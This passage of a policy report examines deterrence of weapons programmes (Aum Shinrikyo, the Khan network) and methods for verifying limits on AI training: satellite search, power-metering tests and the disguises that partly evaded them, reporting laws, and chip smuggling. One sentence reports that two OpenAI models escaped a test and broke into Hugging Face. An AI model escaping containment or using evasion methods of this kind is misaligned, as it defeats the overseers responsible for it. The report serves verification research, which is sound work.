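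Both accounts can be right, because they concern different decisions. Leaders who had got away with three murders might well have felt free to try a larger attack, and might still have cleared out a laboratory when they expected a search. Bleek's claim is harder to test, because it depends on how the cult would have behaved after a serious punishment, and Aum received none before 1995. The closest it came was the arrests of 1990, which interrupted the work but also strengthened its belief that a conspiracy was trying to destroy it.

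Research on other violent groups gives only limited support to the idea that a firm response deters them. START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, reviewed studies of police and military action and found mixed results. One of the studies examined British interventions in Northern Ireland and found that only one, a military occupation called Operation Motorman, deterred attacks by the Irish Republican Army (IRA).

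A third explanation is that Aum's own incompetence was mainly what held it back. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, attributes the biological failure to the difficulty of obtaining and spreading lethal strains, and to a paranoid, fantasy-prone atmosphere that harmed scientific judgement. Al-Qaeda's experience supports the technical part of this explanation. It tried to obtain anthrax in Afghanistan, where the Taliban sheltered it and it had little to fear from local police. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) describes the effort as poorly carried out and without results.

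Incompetence explains less about the chemical programme, because Aum did make sarin and kill people with it. Its leaders planned to produce 70 tonnes in a factory that Aum failed to run, but Nakagawa thought Aum would have managed mass production within a few more years. If he was right, the 1995 raids prevented a far more dangerous programme. The delays from police pressure and technical failure also overlap, because secrecy caused some of the technical failures, and nobody can say how Aum's scientists would have done if they had been free to ask for help.

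### When an expected raid brings an attack forward

Aum reacted to the threat of a raid in January 1995 by destroying its sarin, and to the threat in March by using it. A simple comparison suggests why. Suppose that an attack now is worth a to the group, a better-prepared attack later is worth w, and the chance that police will stop the later attack is p. The group gains by attacking now if

a > (1 − p) × w

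If a later attack would be worth four times as much to the group as an immediate one, the group waits as long as it thinks the chance of losing the weapon first is below 75 per cent. After a newspaper story, the group can still have some hope of hiding the evidence and starting again, but news of an imminent raid can remove that hope. The purpose of the raid may also have mattered. In January the leaders could expect a clean site to satisfy the police, but in March the police were coming about a kidnapping, and destroying chemicals could not protect the leaders from that charge.

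Accounts of the cult's aim differ. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported evidence that the leaders wanted to disrupt the investigation and gain time to flee or destroy evidence, but the attack did not stop the raids. Danzig and colleagues add that the leaders timed it for the arrival of staff at police headquarters, and probably also wanted a catastrophe that would confirm Asahara's prophecies.

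The police may have made a leak more likely by preparing carefully. The Los Angeles Times (1995) cited Japanese media reports that the police had been planning a raid for many weeks and feared that there was nerve gas in the compounds. The army lent them several thousand gas masks and protective suits and, the day before the attack, trained them to use the equipment. A faster operation would have given the cult less warning but sent officers into a suspected nerve gas plant without protection. Police in this position could tell fewer people, and try to arrest the leaders and seize the weapons at the same time.

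The leak probably affected the date and quality of the attack more than Aum's intention to carry one out. Aum had already used sarin in Matsumoto when no raid was pending. On 15 March 1995, three days before Asahara reportedly learned of the coming raid, members had tried to release botulinum toxin, a nerve poison made by bacteria, at the same Tokyo station. Leaving the cult alone would have given it time to make purer sarin and rebuild its equipment. But a surprise raid would have been far safer for the people on the trains that morning.

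### Whether the work ended, paused or moved

A.Q. Khan, who had helped build Pakistan's bomb, ran a network that dealt in nuclear equipment, but like Aum it depended on private individuals whom police could arrest. From 1987 it sold centrifuge designs and parts to Iran, and later to North Korea and Libya, using workshops and trading companies in several countries. American and British intelligence agencies knew a good deal about the network by 2000, but they watched it for about three more years to discover its full extent, while it kept supplying Libya. In October 2003 they had a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to Italy, where officials removed thousands of centrifuge parts bound for Libya.

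Khan confessed on television in February 2004. Pakistan's president pardoned him but kept him under house arrest for about five years. Police in other countries arrested several of his associates, and South African police seized 11 shipping containers of equipment for Libya's enrichment plant.

The network stopped trading, but the effect on its customers varied. Libya ended its programme, though the seizure was not the only cause, because Libya had begun talks with Britain and the United States seven months before the ship was stopped. Iran already had the designs and was making its own centrifuges. North Korea went on to build the plant it showed to American visitors in 2010. The network had delivered the most useful goods to both countries before the raids closed it. Investigators also found nuclear weapon designs on computers belonging to a Swiss family in the network, and could not establish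 who else had copies. Three years of extra surveillance had helped the agencies identify more of the network, but every sale in that time risked spreading knowledge that later raids could not recover.

The Islamic State controlled cities in Iraq and Syria, so its opponents attacked its chemical weapons unit mainly with aircraft and soldiers. In January 2015 an air strike near Mosul killed an engineer who had worked in Saddam Hussein's chemical weapons programme, but the group still used mustard gas later that year. American special forces captured another senior figure in the unit in early 2016, and aircraft then bombed sites linked to the chemical work, but the group's chemical attacks continued.

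Losing territory seems to have hurt the unit more than losing experts did. The analysis firm IHS Markit counted 13 alleged chemical attacks by the group in Syria in the second half of 2016, but only one in the first months of 2017, when Iraqi forces were retaking Mosul. It inferred that the group had no production site outside the city. Killing and capturing experts may still have kept the weapons crude, though nobody can show what those men would have achieved. Some of the effort also moved abroad. In 2017 two brothers in Sydney began building a poison gas device with guidance from an Islamic State contact, and Australian police arrested them before they finished it.

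Police have also stopped much smaller plots. In November 2025 officers in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a doctor and two other men, and accused the doctor of preparing ricin, a plant poison, under the direction of a contact abroad. A German court has tested similar evidence more fully. In 2020 it sentenced a man to ten years in prison for making ricin in his Cologne flat for an attack. Police had arrested him in 2018 after a foreign intelligence agency noticed his online purchases. His arrest ended the work because he had no larger organisation to continue it. In the Indian case, if the police are right, the contact abroad could recruit someone else.

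### Groups missing from the record

There are very few cases to generalise from. Bleek counts only two known attempts by non-state actors to make biological weapons and spread them through the air, Aum's and the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. The FBI concluded that an American government scientist had sent the letters, but he died before he could be tried, and some experts doubt the conclusion. If the FBI was right, he already had the skills and routine access to the bacteria, so the secrecy that kept specialists out of Aum's programme would have hindered him little.

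The known cases also leave out groups that the police never noticed. Some may have worked undisturbed for years and failed for technical reasons, which would mean that incompetence stops more groups than police pressure does. Others may never have started because they feared arrest, and the selection effect that hides the successes of sanctions would also hide these groups. Because Aum did start, its case can show how much a determined group loses when it expects the police, but not whether fear of arrest keeps other groups from starting.

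## Tests of methods for detecting large AI training runs

No treaty limits the size of AI training runs, so nobody can yet observe whether monitoring would deter or delay violators. Researchers have instead tested how well particular methods detect training. Their results are early estimates of d, the chance that inspectors who look at a site will notice a violation.

### The task and six ways to do it

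*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides an inspectorate's work into checking declared computing, accounting for all other use of known data centres, and finding hidden data centres. It covers only activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months.

A violator has to get past only one of these checks and will choose the weakest. Suppose inspectors would catch 90 per cent of false declarations and 90 per cent of undeclared work at known sites, but would find only 20 per cent of hidden sites. The whole regime would then detect a violation about 20 per cent of the time, which is barely enough to deter a state that would lose four times as much if caught as it stood to gain.

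Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Each layer is a family of similar methods and could in principle cover the whole task alone, so using several would provide backup.

| Layer | How it would work | State of readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep signed records of the work they do | Needs research, and perhaps new chips |
| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data passing between chips | Needs research; the strongest version needs redesigned hardware |
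| Analogue sensors | Meters measure power use or other physical signals, and inspectors rerun some of the declared work | Needs research and new equipment |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Ready to use |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Usable with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Governments use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Already in use for other purposes |

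They treat satellite images and inspections of suspected sites as supplements, because a violator could get around these even if inspectors did them well.

The detection layers that are ready for use depend on people. Building a leading AI model takes hundreds of people. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google 1,254 to Gemini. If 300 people knew of a violation and each had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or 78 per cent. With 20 people, it would be under 10 per cent.

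The assumption of independence is generous, because the leaders of a secret project choose its staff and watch them. Even the Soviet biological weapons programme, which had tens of thousands of staff, ran for about 15 years before a defector exposed it. Baker and colleagues therefore call the effectiveness of these layers unclear.

Security features in chips would give inspectors the most direct view of the work. But the operator has physical control of the chips, and inspectors may not trust the company that made them. Researchers with small budgets have several times broken the security features of leading firms' hardware. Manufacturers often cannot repair such flaws in chips they have already sold, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate taps and sensors avoid some of these problems because inspectors could add them to existing data centres. Baker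 and colleagues still expected that violators could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until research made substantial progress.

To check a declaration, inspectors would rerun randomly chosen parts of the declared work, much as the IAEA measures a random sample of the items in a store. The operator would supply its code, data and intermediate results. Since no company wants a rival government to see this material, Baker and colleagues propose small computing centres that both sides guard. Inspectors would run the machines, and the operator would make sure that only a short verdict left the building. Governments would still have to build these centres, and researchers would need better tests for fabricated records.

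### How large a hidden data centre must be

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate how large a data centre must be for outsiders to find it. They think a site that nobody is trying to hide is mostly detectable at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts. Below that size, the chance of detection falls sharply. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 10,000 H100 chips could do about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, which is above the limits in some treaty proposals.

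The main reason for the drop is cooling. Chips turn their electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes it is visible from above. A hall for 10,000 chips needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor but a large cooling plant. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones, so cooling towers beside a small hall look odd. Smaller data centres can use more ordinary equipment:

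| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What a satellite could see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units |

Electricity records are less useful for finding smaller sites, because many more sites use similar amounts of power. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Millions of ordinary businesses also use about as much power as a 100-chip site. A screening method that flagged 1 per cent of innocent sites would produce about 13 false leads among 1,325 large data centres, 300 among 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and 10,000 among a million businesses, far more than inspectors could visit.

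Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their 10-megawatt figure rests on a single analysis by Joshua Clymer, who wrote a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed every smaller one, but there were only four smaller sites, of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The smallest site it can detect could therefore be anywhere between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Intelligence agencies may also be able to find smaller sites than researchers using public images can.

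Counting chips gives a separate check on how much computing could be hidden. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the world had 20.2 million advanced AI chips and traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. They use that number as an approximate upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

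The figure of one million is a judgement about how many chips would stay untraced, given alongside a wider range of hundreds of thousands to millions. It is a loose ceiling, because a million H100 chips in one place would draw about a gigawatt and be hard to miss. Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI had located the buildings for just 15 per cent of the world's chips, although it had looked only for large sites.

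Deliberate concealment makes all these estimates less reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the largest would be difficult to hide. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) place underwater sites among the less likely hiding places, partly because satellites could see the construction and maintenance. Spreading training over many small sites makes any search for large buildings less effective. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) recommends whistleblowing and chip tracking as countermeasures.

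Tracking new chips looks more promising than searching for existing ones. Very few companies make advanced chips or the machines and memory they require, so Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. Inspectors would then need to search for hidden chips only once, when an agreement began. Any chips they missed, including smuggled ones, could stay hidden. The search also has to cover smaller sites as better training methods reduce the computing needed for a dangerous model.

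### Recognising training by its power use

At a known data centre, inspectors need to check whether the operator is doing what it declared. An agreement might allow inference, which is running a finished model for users, but forbid training a new one. Both activities keep the same chips busy, but they use power differently. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Power use also fluctuates during inference for many users, but usually without a steady rhythm.

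Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on a data centre's power supply could detect this rhythm. They had no recordings from a real data centre, so they simulated the power use. Each simulated site ran one dominant job, either training or inference, and several smaller training jobs in the background.

The rhythm of a training run can drift because a slow or overheated chip holds up all the others. In the simulations, a test that looked for a peak at a single frequency found 98 per cent of runs with a steady rhythm but only 23 per cent when the rhythm drifted moderately. Kimpson and colleagues therefore adapted a technique that sonar operators and gravitational-wave astronomers use to follow a changing tone.

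Their program cuts five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames. In each frame it calculates the contrast of every frequency, which is the logarithm of its strength divided by the median strength in that frame. It then searches for the path from frame to frame with the highest score:

score = (total contrast along the path − total steps in frequency) / number of frames

Training gives a high score because its rhythm stands out in every frame and changes slowly. Random fluctuations also produce strong frequencies, but these jump widely from frame to frame, which lowers the score.

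The program raises an alarm when a reading scores above a threshold that only 1 per cent of readings from honest sites would reach. At that threshold it detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs, even when the rhythm drifted widely. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over half a second or less. At one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33 per cent.

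A 1 per cent false-alarm rate is too high for continuous monitoring. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so an honest data centre would set off about three alarms daily. To watch a site for longer, Kimpson and colleagues combine the evidence from successive periods. They convert each score into p, the share of honest readings that would score at least as high, and multiply together the values of

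1 / (2√p)

The method multiplies together the evidence from each period and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A suspicious period with p = 0.01 multiplies the evidence by 5, while an ordinary one with p = 0.5 multiplies it by about 0.7. In 2,000 simulated days of honest operation, this rule gave three false alarms.

They also tried eight kinds of disguise. Seven hid training in at most a quarter of the five-minute periods. The strongest version of the eighth hid it in 73 per cent of periods, but the combined test caught 87 per cent of those runs within a day.

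Of 200 runs with this disguise, 26 escaped detection for the whole day. Longer monitoring would not have caught most of them, because in 25 of the 26 the evidence was not growing on average. Whatever defeats inspectors on one day may defeat them every day, as with a secret site that no agency knows about.

Disguising a run takes much more computing, however. Kimpson and colleagues measured how much more by training a small language model on one Nvidia A100, an older chip than the H100. The strongest version of the disguise needed 93 per cent more computing to produce an equally good model. Another version needed 267 per cent more, and the combined test caught every run that used it within six hours. If the 93 per cent increase held for a large run, 90 days of training would become about 174 on the same chips, so monitoring would delay even a run that it failed to detect.

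This estimate of delay is uncertain. The model had 30 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and Meta's largest Llama 3 model has more than 10,000 times as many. Better tuning of the training reduced the extra computing from 93 to 81 per cent, and an operator might find a disguise that needs less extra computing than the eight that Kimpson and colleagues tried.

False alarms could also be more common at real sites. Kimpson and colleagues wrote their own model of inference and have not compared it with recordings. Some lawful work, including certain kinds of bulk inference, has a steady rhythm, and the chips' own power controls can produce one. Inspectors would therefore need to learn what is normal at each site before acting on an alarm.

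### Measurements on real chips

Tests on single chips support the idea that power use can reveal training. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the power draw of an Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. Their program distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on AI models that were new to the program. They then tried four ways of disguising the work. According to Kimpson and colleagues, the method can withstand many disguises but not all, and the four tested reduced training speed by between 28 and 69 per cent.

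Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe to the chip's power cables and took ten million readings a second. A meter for a whole building would take readings about a million times less often and would measure only the chips' combined power use. But a single chip never has to wait for others, so its power use varies much less in each training cycle. Kimpson and colleagues found a change of only about 0.4 per cent on an A100, whereas published measurements suggest a drop of about 30 per cent in each cycle of a large run. Tests on one chip could therefore make large runs look either easier or harder to detect than they are.

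Inspectors could avoid installing probes by reading the chips' own activity counters. Rahman and Tajdari tested this approach in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). Kimpson and colleagues report that it identified training with 98.2 per cent accuracy, but only 43 to 87 per cent for the hardest disguised cases. The operator also controls the counters and might falsify them. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) uses measurements of the current supplied to H200 chips for the harder task of checking what an operator has declared.

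### What a power meter cannot measure

A compute threshold limits the amount of computing, which is much harder to infer from power use than the type of work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from the relation

energy = (operations × energy per operation) + overhead

An outside meter measures only total energy use. If one operation can take anywhere from 1 to 2 units of energy, a reading of 100 units could mean anywhere from 50 to 100 operations. In tests on an A100 GPU, the energy per operation varied about twofold within the type of arithmetic an operator was assumed to declare, and about 25-fold across all the types tested.

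Kimpson and colleagues express hidden computing as a share of what the chip could do if it spent all its time on the declared type of arithmetic. An auditor who knows only the energy total and the type of arithmetic cannot rule out hidden computing of up to 1.16 times that capacity. The share can exceed 1 because the chip does some types of arithmetic faster than others. This worst case assumes that every uncertain quantity favours the violator, and perhaps no real violator could achieve it. When the researchers tried to hide work on a real chip, they managed 0.41 of capacity while using no more energy than an honest run might. The true limit for this chip is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

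Further checks and assumptions reduce the worst case, each one building on the last:

| What the auditor adds | Hidden computing it cannot exclude |
|---|---|
| Energy total and declared type of arithmetic | 1.16 |
| Rerunning the declared work on its own chips | 0.34 |
| Assuming that hidden work resembles AI calculations already measured | 0.071 |
| Narrowing the estimate of overhead | 0.059 |

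Rerunning the declared work gives the largest improvement, but this method works only if the auditor knows the clock speed at which the operator's chips ran. No independent way to check the clock speed is ready for use, and without one the figure stays at about 1. The next step depends on an assumption about what a violator would compute, and no inspector could confirm that assumption.

Even the lowest figure, 0.059 of a chip's capacity, could matter at a large site, because across 100,000 chips it would equal the full output of 5,900. However, Kimpson and colleagues measured individual chips and do not extend their result to whole data centres.

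In the simulations, a meter could usually detect training at a site that had declared only inference, but it could not confirm that a permitted training run had stayed below a limit. A ban on all training at a particular site would therefore be easier to check with a meter than a cap on the amount of training.

A power meter also has to be in place during the training run, because power use can't be measured afterwards. At Yongbyon, by contrast, inspectors used laboratory samples to date plutonium work long after it had ended. Inspectors who arrived after a training run would have to rely on records, staff accounts and rerun computations.

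### How far the tests have gone

Most of these methods have passed only part of the way from an idea to a working inspection system:

| Method | What researchers have tried | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite search | A program run on images of data centres | A test against sites that someone has hidden |
| Power probe on a chip | One H200 | A test on a large cluster |
| Power meter for a whole site | Simulated readings, with some costs of disguise measured on an A100 | A test at a working data centre |
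| Measuring the amount of computing | Individual A100 chips, read through their own energy counters | An outside meter and many chips |
| Security features in chips | A pilot project that tested AI models confidentially | Proof that they can resist a state |
| Network taps | Designs | Suitable devices and a test against a violator |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Long use in other fields | Use under an AI agreement |

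The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran the pilot project with Anthropic and OpenMined. The project used chip features that keep data secret during a calculation, which could help inspectors test a model without copying it. But all the participants were cooperating, and inspectors would need these features to work even when the operator was trying to defeat them.

Kimpson and colleagues plan to attach an external meter to a real training cluster but do not yet have the equipment. Such a test would probably be better evidence of how well metering works than another simulation. But the researchers would still be choosing how to disguise the training themselves. A government would have more money and time to look for a better disguise, which is why Baker and colleagues want outside experts to attack each system before anyone relies on it.

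### Limits on research, where there may be no large run

AI also improves through better training methods, which researchers can often develop with very little computing power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers how governments could verify a ban on some of this research. It cites an estimate that about half of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less than 8 H100-equivalents to develop. Satellite detection works well for clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents, which are more than 1,000 times larger, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster as small as those used for this research.

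Many ideas that work at a small scale fail at a larger one, so researchers may need a larger cluster to find out which ideas will improve a leading model. Controls on large clusters could therefore delay some forbidden research even if inspectors never found the early, small experiments.

Scher lists 28 measures in four groups. Eight target secret projects, for instance through search warrants and sting operations. Twelve apply to known AI developers, five check how declared chips are used, and three are meant to keep dangerous knowledge and AI systems from spreading. A few, such as teaching researchers the rules, do not verify anything but might make violations less likely.

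Several of the measures have precedents. The US financial regulator gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects with their help, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. American nuclear power plants have had resident government inspectors since 1978, and Scher suggests similarly placing full-time auditors at AI companies. Software could also review a company's code and report only suspected violations, although inspectors would have to make sure that nobody had tampered with the software and that it covered all the code.

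According to Scher, the easiest measures to introduce are whistleblowing, interviews, ordinary intelligence work and signed statements from employees. Some of these would achieve little alone. A company could ask five employees from different divisions to certify that it was doing no forbidden research, but a competent violator would choose people who did not know about the research or would lie. Measures that check how chips are being used need much more development. Some of the measures could also help a government suppress legitimate research or watch its political opponents.

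One proposal would catch forbidden research when someone tried to use it. A secret project might invent a better training method on a few hidden chips, then need a large data centre to get the full benefit. If inspectors reviewed all training code at monitored data centres, they could notice a method that nobody had published or declared. These inspections would not work against a project with a large hidden data centre.

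Scher expects a criminal ban to deter most of the work. The paper's informal estimate, which Scher calls speculative, is that effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level. If 10,000 people now do such research, the equivalent of 100 to 1,000 would continue. Because of the selection effect, they would probably include the most determined researchers and those working for a government that did not intend to prosecute them.

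Secret data centres are the hardest problem in Scher's analysis, and automating research would make it worse. A hidden research project currently needs both chips and rare experts, whom intelligence agencies can watch and inspectors can interview. Once AI systems can do the research, a hidden project would still need chips but very few people, so there would be few potential whistleblowers.

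## AI reporting laws and chip export controls in practice

Governments already enforce two kinds of rules on AI computing. Reporting laws require developers to tell regulators about their most powerful models, and American export controls are meant to keep the best AI chips out of China. These rules are the closest thing to field evidence on a training ban, because companies and smugglers have had to decide whether to comply with them. But neither rule bans training runs, so they can't show whether a ban would deter or delay them.

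### Laws that make developers report

The European Union's AI Act imposes the most direct duty to report a training run. It covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks, and presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A cluster of 10,000 H100 chips running at 40 per cent of peak speed would pass this threshold in about a month. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of such a run at tens of millions of euros.

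A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*. Companies usually plan runs of this size in advance, so the notice should arrive before training ends. The Commission can still designate an unreported model as a systemic risk if it learns of the model.

These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). It can also demand access to a model or order the developer to withdraw it from the market.

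Fines of this size could deter even if detection is unlikely. A company with a turnover of €10 billion risks a fine of up to €300 million. If hiding a model would save it €10 million, the deterrence condition requires a detection probability of only 10/(10 + 300), or about 3 per cent, provided that the company expects the full fine. It may not expect the full fine, because the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes talks with developers as the AI Office's first choice and fines as an option if talks fail.

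The AI Office also has few people to check what developers report. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, more than 30 companies received one because they had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor joined the informal talks. The missing summaries concern training data, not the size of training runs, and they are easy to notice because developers have to publish them. An unreported training run leaves no similar gap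 in the public record, particularly if the developer never releases the model.

In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped from a test and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. The EU has since opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which may help it learn of problems that companies don't want to publicise.

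California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP, and mainly require safety plans and incident reports rather than notice that a training run is under way. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and, generally, to report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. If a company would save $10 million by breaking the rules, a $1 million fine deters it only if the chance of detection is above 91 per cent, although bad publicity might cost it more than the fine.

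New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The act requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It does not take effect until January 2027, so there is no compliance record yet.

The United States also had a national reporting duty for less than 15 months, too short a time to learn whether companies would report honestly. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP to the Commerce Department. The department proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025.

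### What the chip controls restrict

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 it extended the rules to the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits, but allowed H20 sales again that July. In 2026 it eased the controls on the more powerful H200 in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. Nvidia's best chips, the Blackwell and Rubin generations, remain banned, according to The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026).

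The export controls restrict the supply of chips but do not forbid anyone to train a model. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so American penalties fall mostly on the people who ship them there. A Chinese developer that buys from a local dealer may face little risk of punishment. The controls can therefore deter smugglers and delay developers, but they offer almost no evidence on whether developers would obey a ban on training.

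### Estimates of how many chips get through

CNAS (2023) predicted that Chinese buyers could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year. Its later paper, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), estimated that about 140,000 were smuggled in 2024. It modelled two routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers in other countries. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies abroad, buy large numbers of chips directly from manufacturers and send some of them on to China.

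The researchers also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s. CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable, since a dealer can advertise chips it doesn't have.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated the total number of chips smuggled through 2025 in two ways. The first adds up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say smugglers diverted, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusts for false allegations, failed deliveries and undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each sells, then adds an allowance for sales that bypass dealers. The first method gave about 530,000 and the second about 700,000. Averaging the two simulations gave 660,000.

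| Source | Period | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI, from diversion | Through 2025 | 530,000 H100-equivalents | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from resale | Through 2025 | 700,000 H100-equivalents | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |

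Most of the uncertainty in the diversion estimate comes from not knowing what share of smuggling becomes public. Epoch AI assumed about 25 per cent, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents did reach China, a detection rate of 25 per cent would imply a total of 600,000, while 10 per cent would imply 1.5 million and 80 per cent about 190,000. The agreement between the two methods supports the estimate only modestly, because their ranges are wide and both rely partly on the same news reports.

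In November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis gave a higher estimate, calculating that restricted Nvidia hardware drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had reached China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts this to between 1.5 and 2.1 million chips, depending on the chip model. SemiAnalysis did not publish the number of chips behind its figure, so outsiders can't check it as they can Epoch AI's.

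Nvidia disagrees with all of this. In October 2026 it said that recent court cases had found diversion of less than half of one per cent, "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. But a share based on court cases leaves out any diversion that investigators missed. The much smaller totals that C4ADS, an American nonprofit, found in trade records are also incomplete. It traced shipments worth about $13.4 million but could count only those whose paperwork named the chips.

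### Prosecutions and missing chips

The largest criminal case began in March 2026, when American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro. According to the indictment, an intermediary in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* distinguishes the intermediary's total purchases from the alleged shipments to China. The charges are unproven.

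The defendants allegedly replaced the missing servers with replicas and moved the identification labels onto them to get past audits. An inspector who only counted machines and read labels would have found nothing wrong. Seals that break when removed, or a test of whether each machine can compute, would be harder to fake.

In October 2026 American authorities arrested the owner of another company, Earthmade Computer, over servers worth more than $300 million. Prosecutors say the servers went to China in 2023 and 2024 through countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, with false paperwork about who would use them. In Taiwan, prosecutors accused nine people of arranging the export of 130 Nvidia-based servers, of which 74 reached China. In these cases many of the alleged shipments had arrived before any arrests. The prosecutions may discourage other smugglers, but they do not recover the chips.

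CNAS estimated that three reported chip-smuggling cases earned the smugglers about $140 million, while the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had about $55 million a year to enforce all its export controls.

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, became the best-known suspect because about 50,000 of its Nvidia processors were reportedly unaccounted for. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 since 2023, but Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at its sites. The IAEA uses the same subtraction to find missing nuclear material. The gap in Megaspeed's count does not prove that the processors went to China, and the company has denied wrongdoing.

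Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's advanced chips into China, according to WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He had long said that nobody was diverting the chips there. He told senators that Nvidia had not knowingly broken export law and had found no proof against Megaspeed. He blamed companies far down the supply chain, which he said Nvidia could not control.

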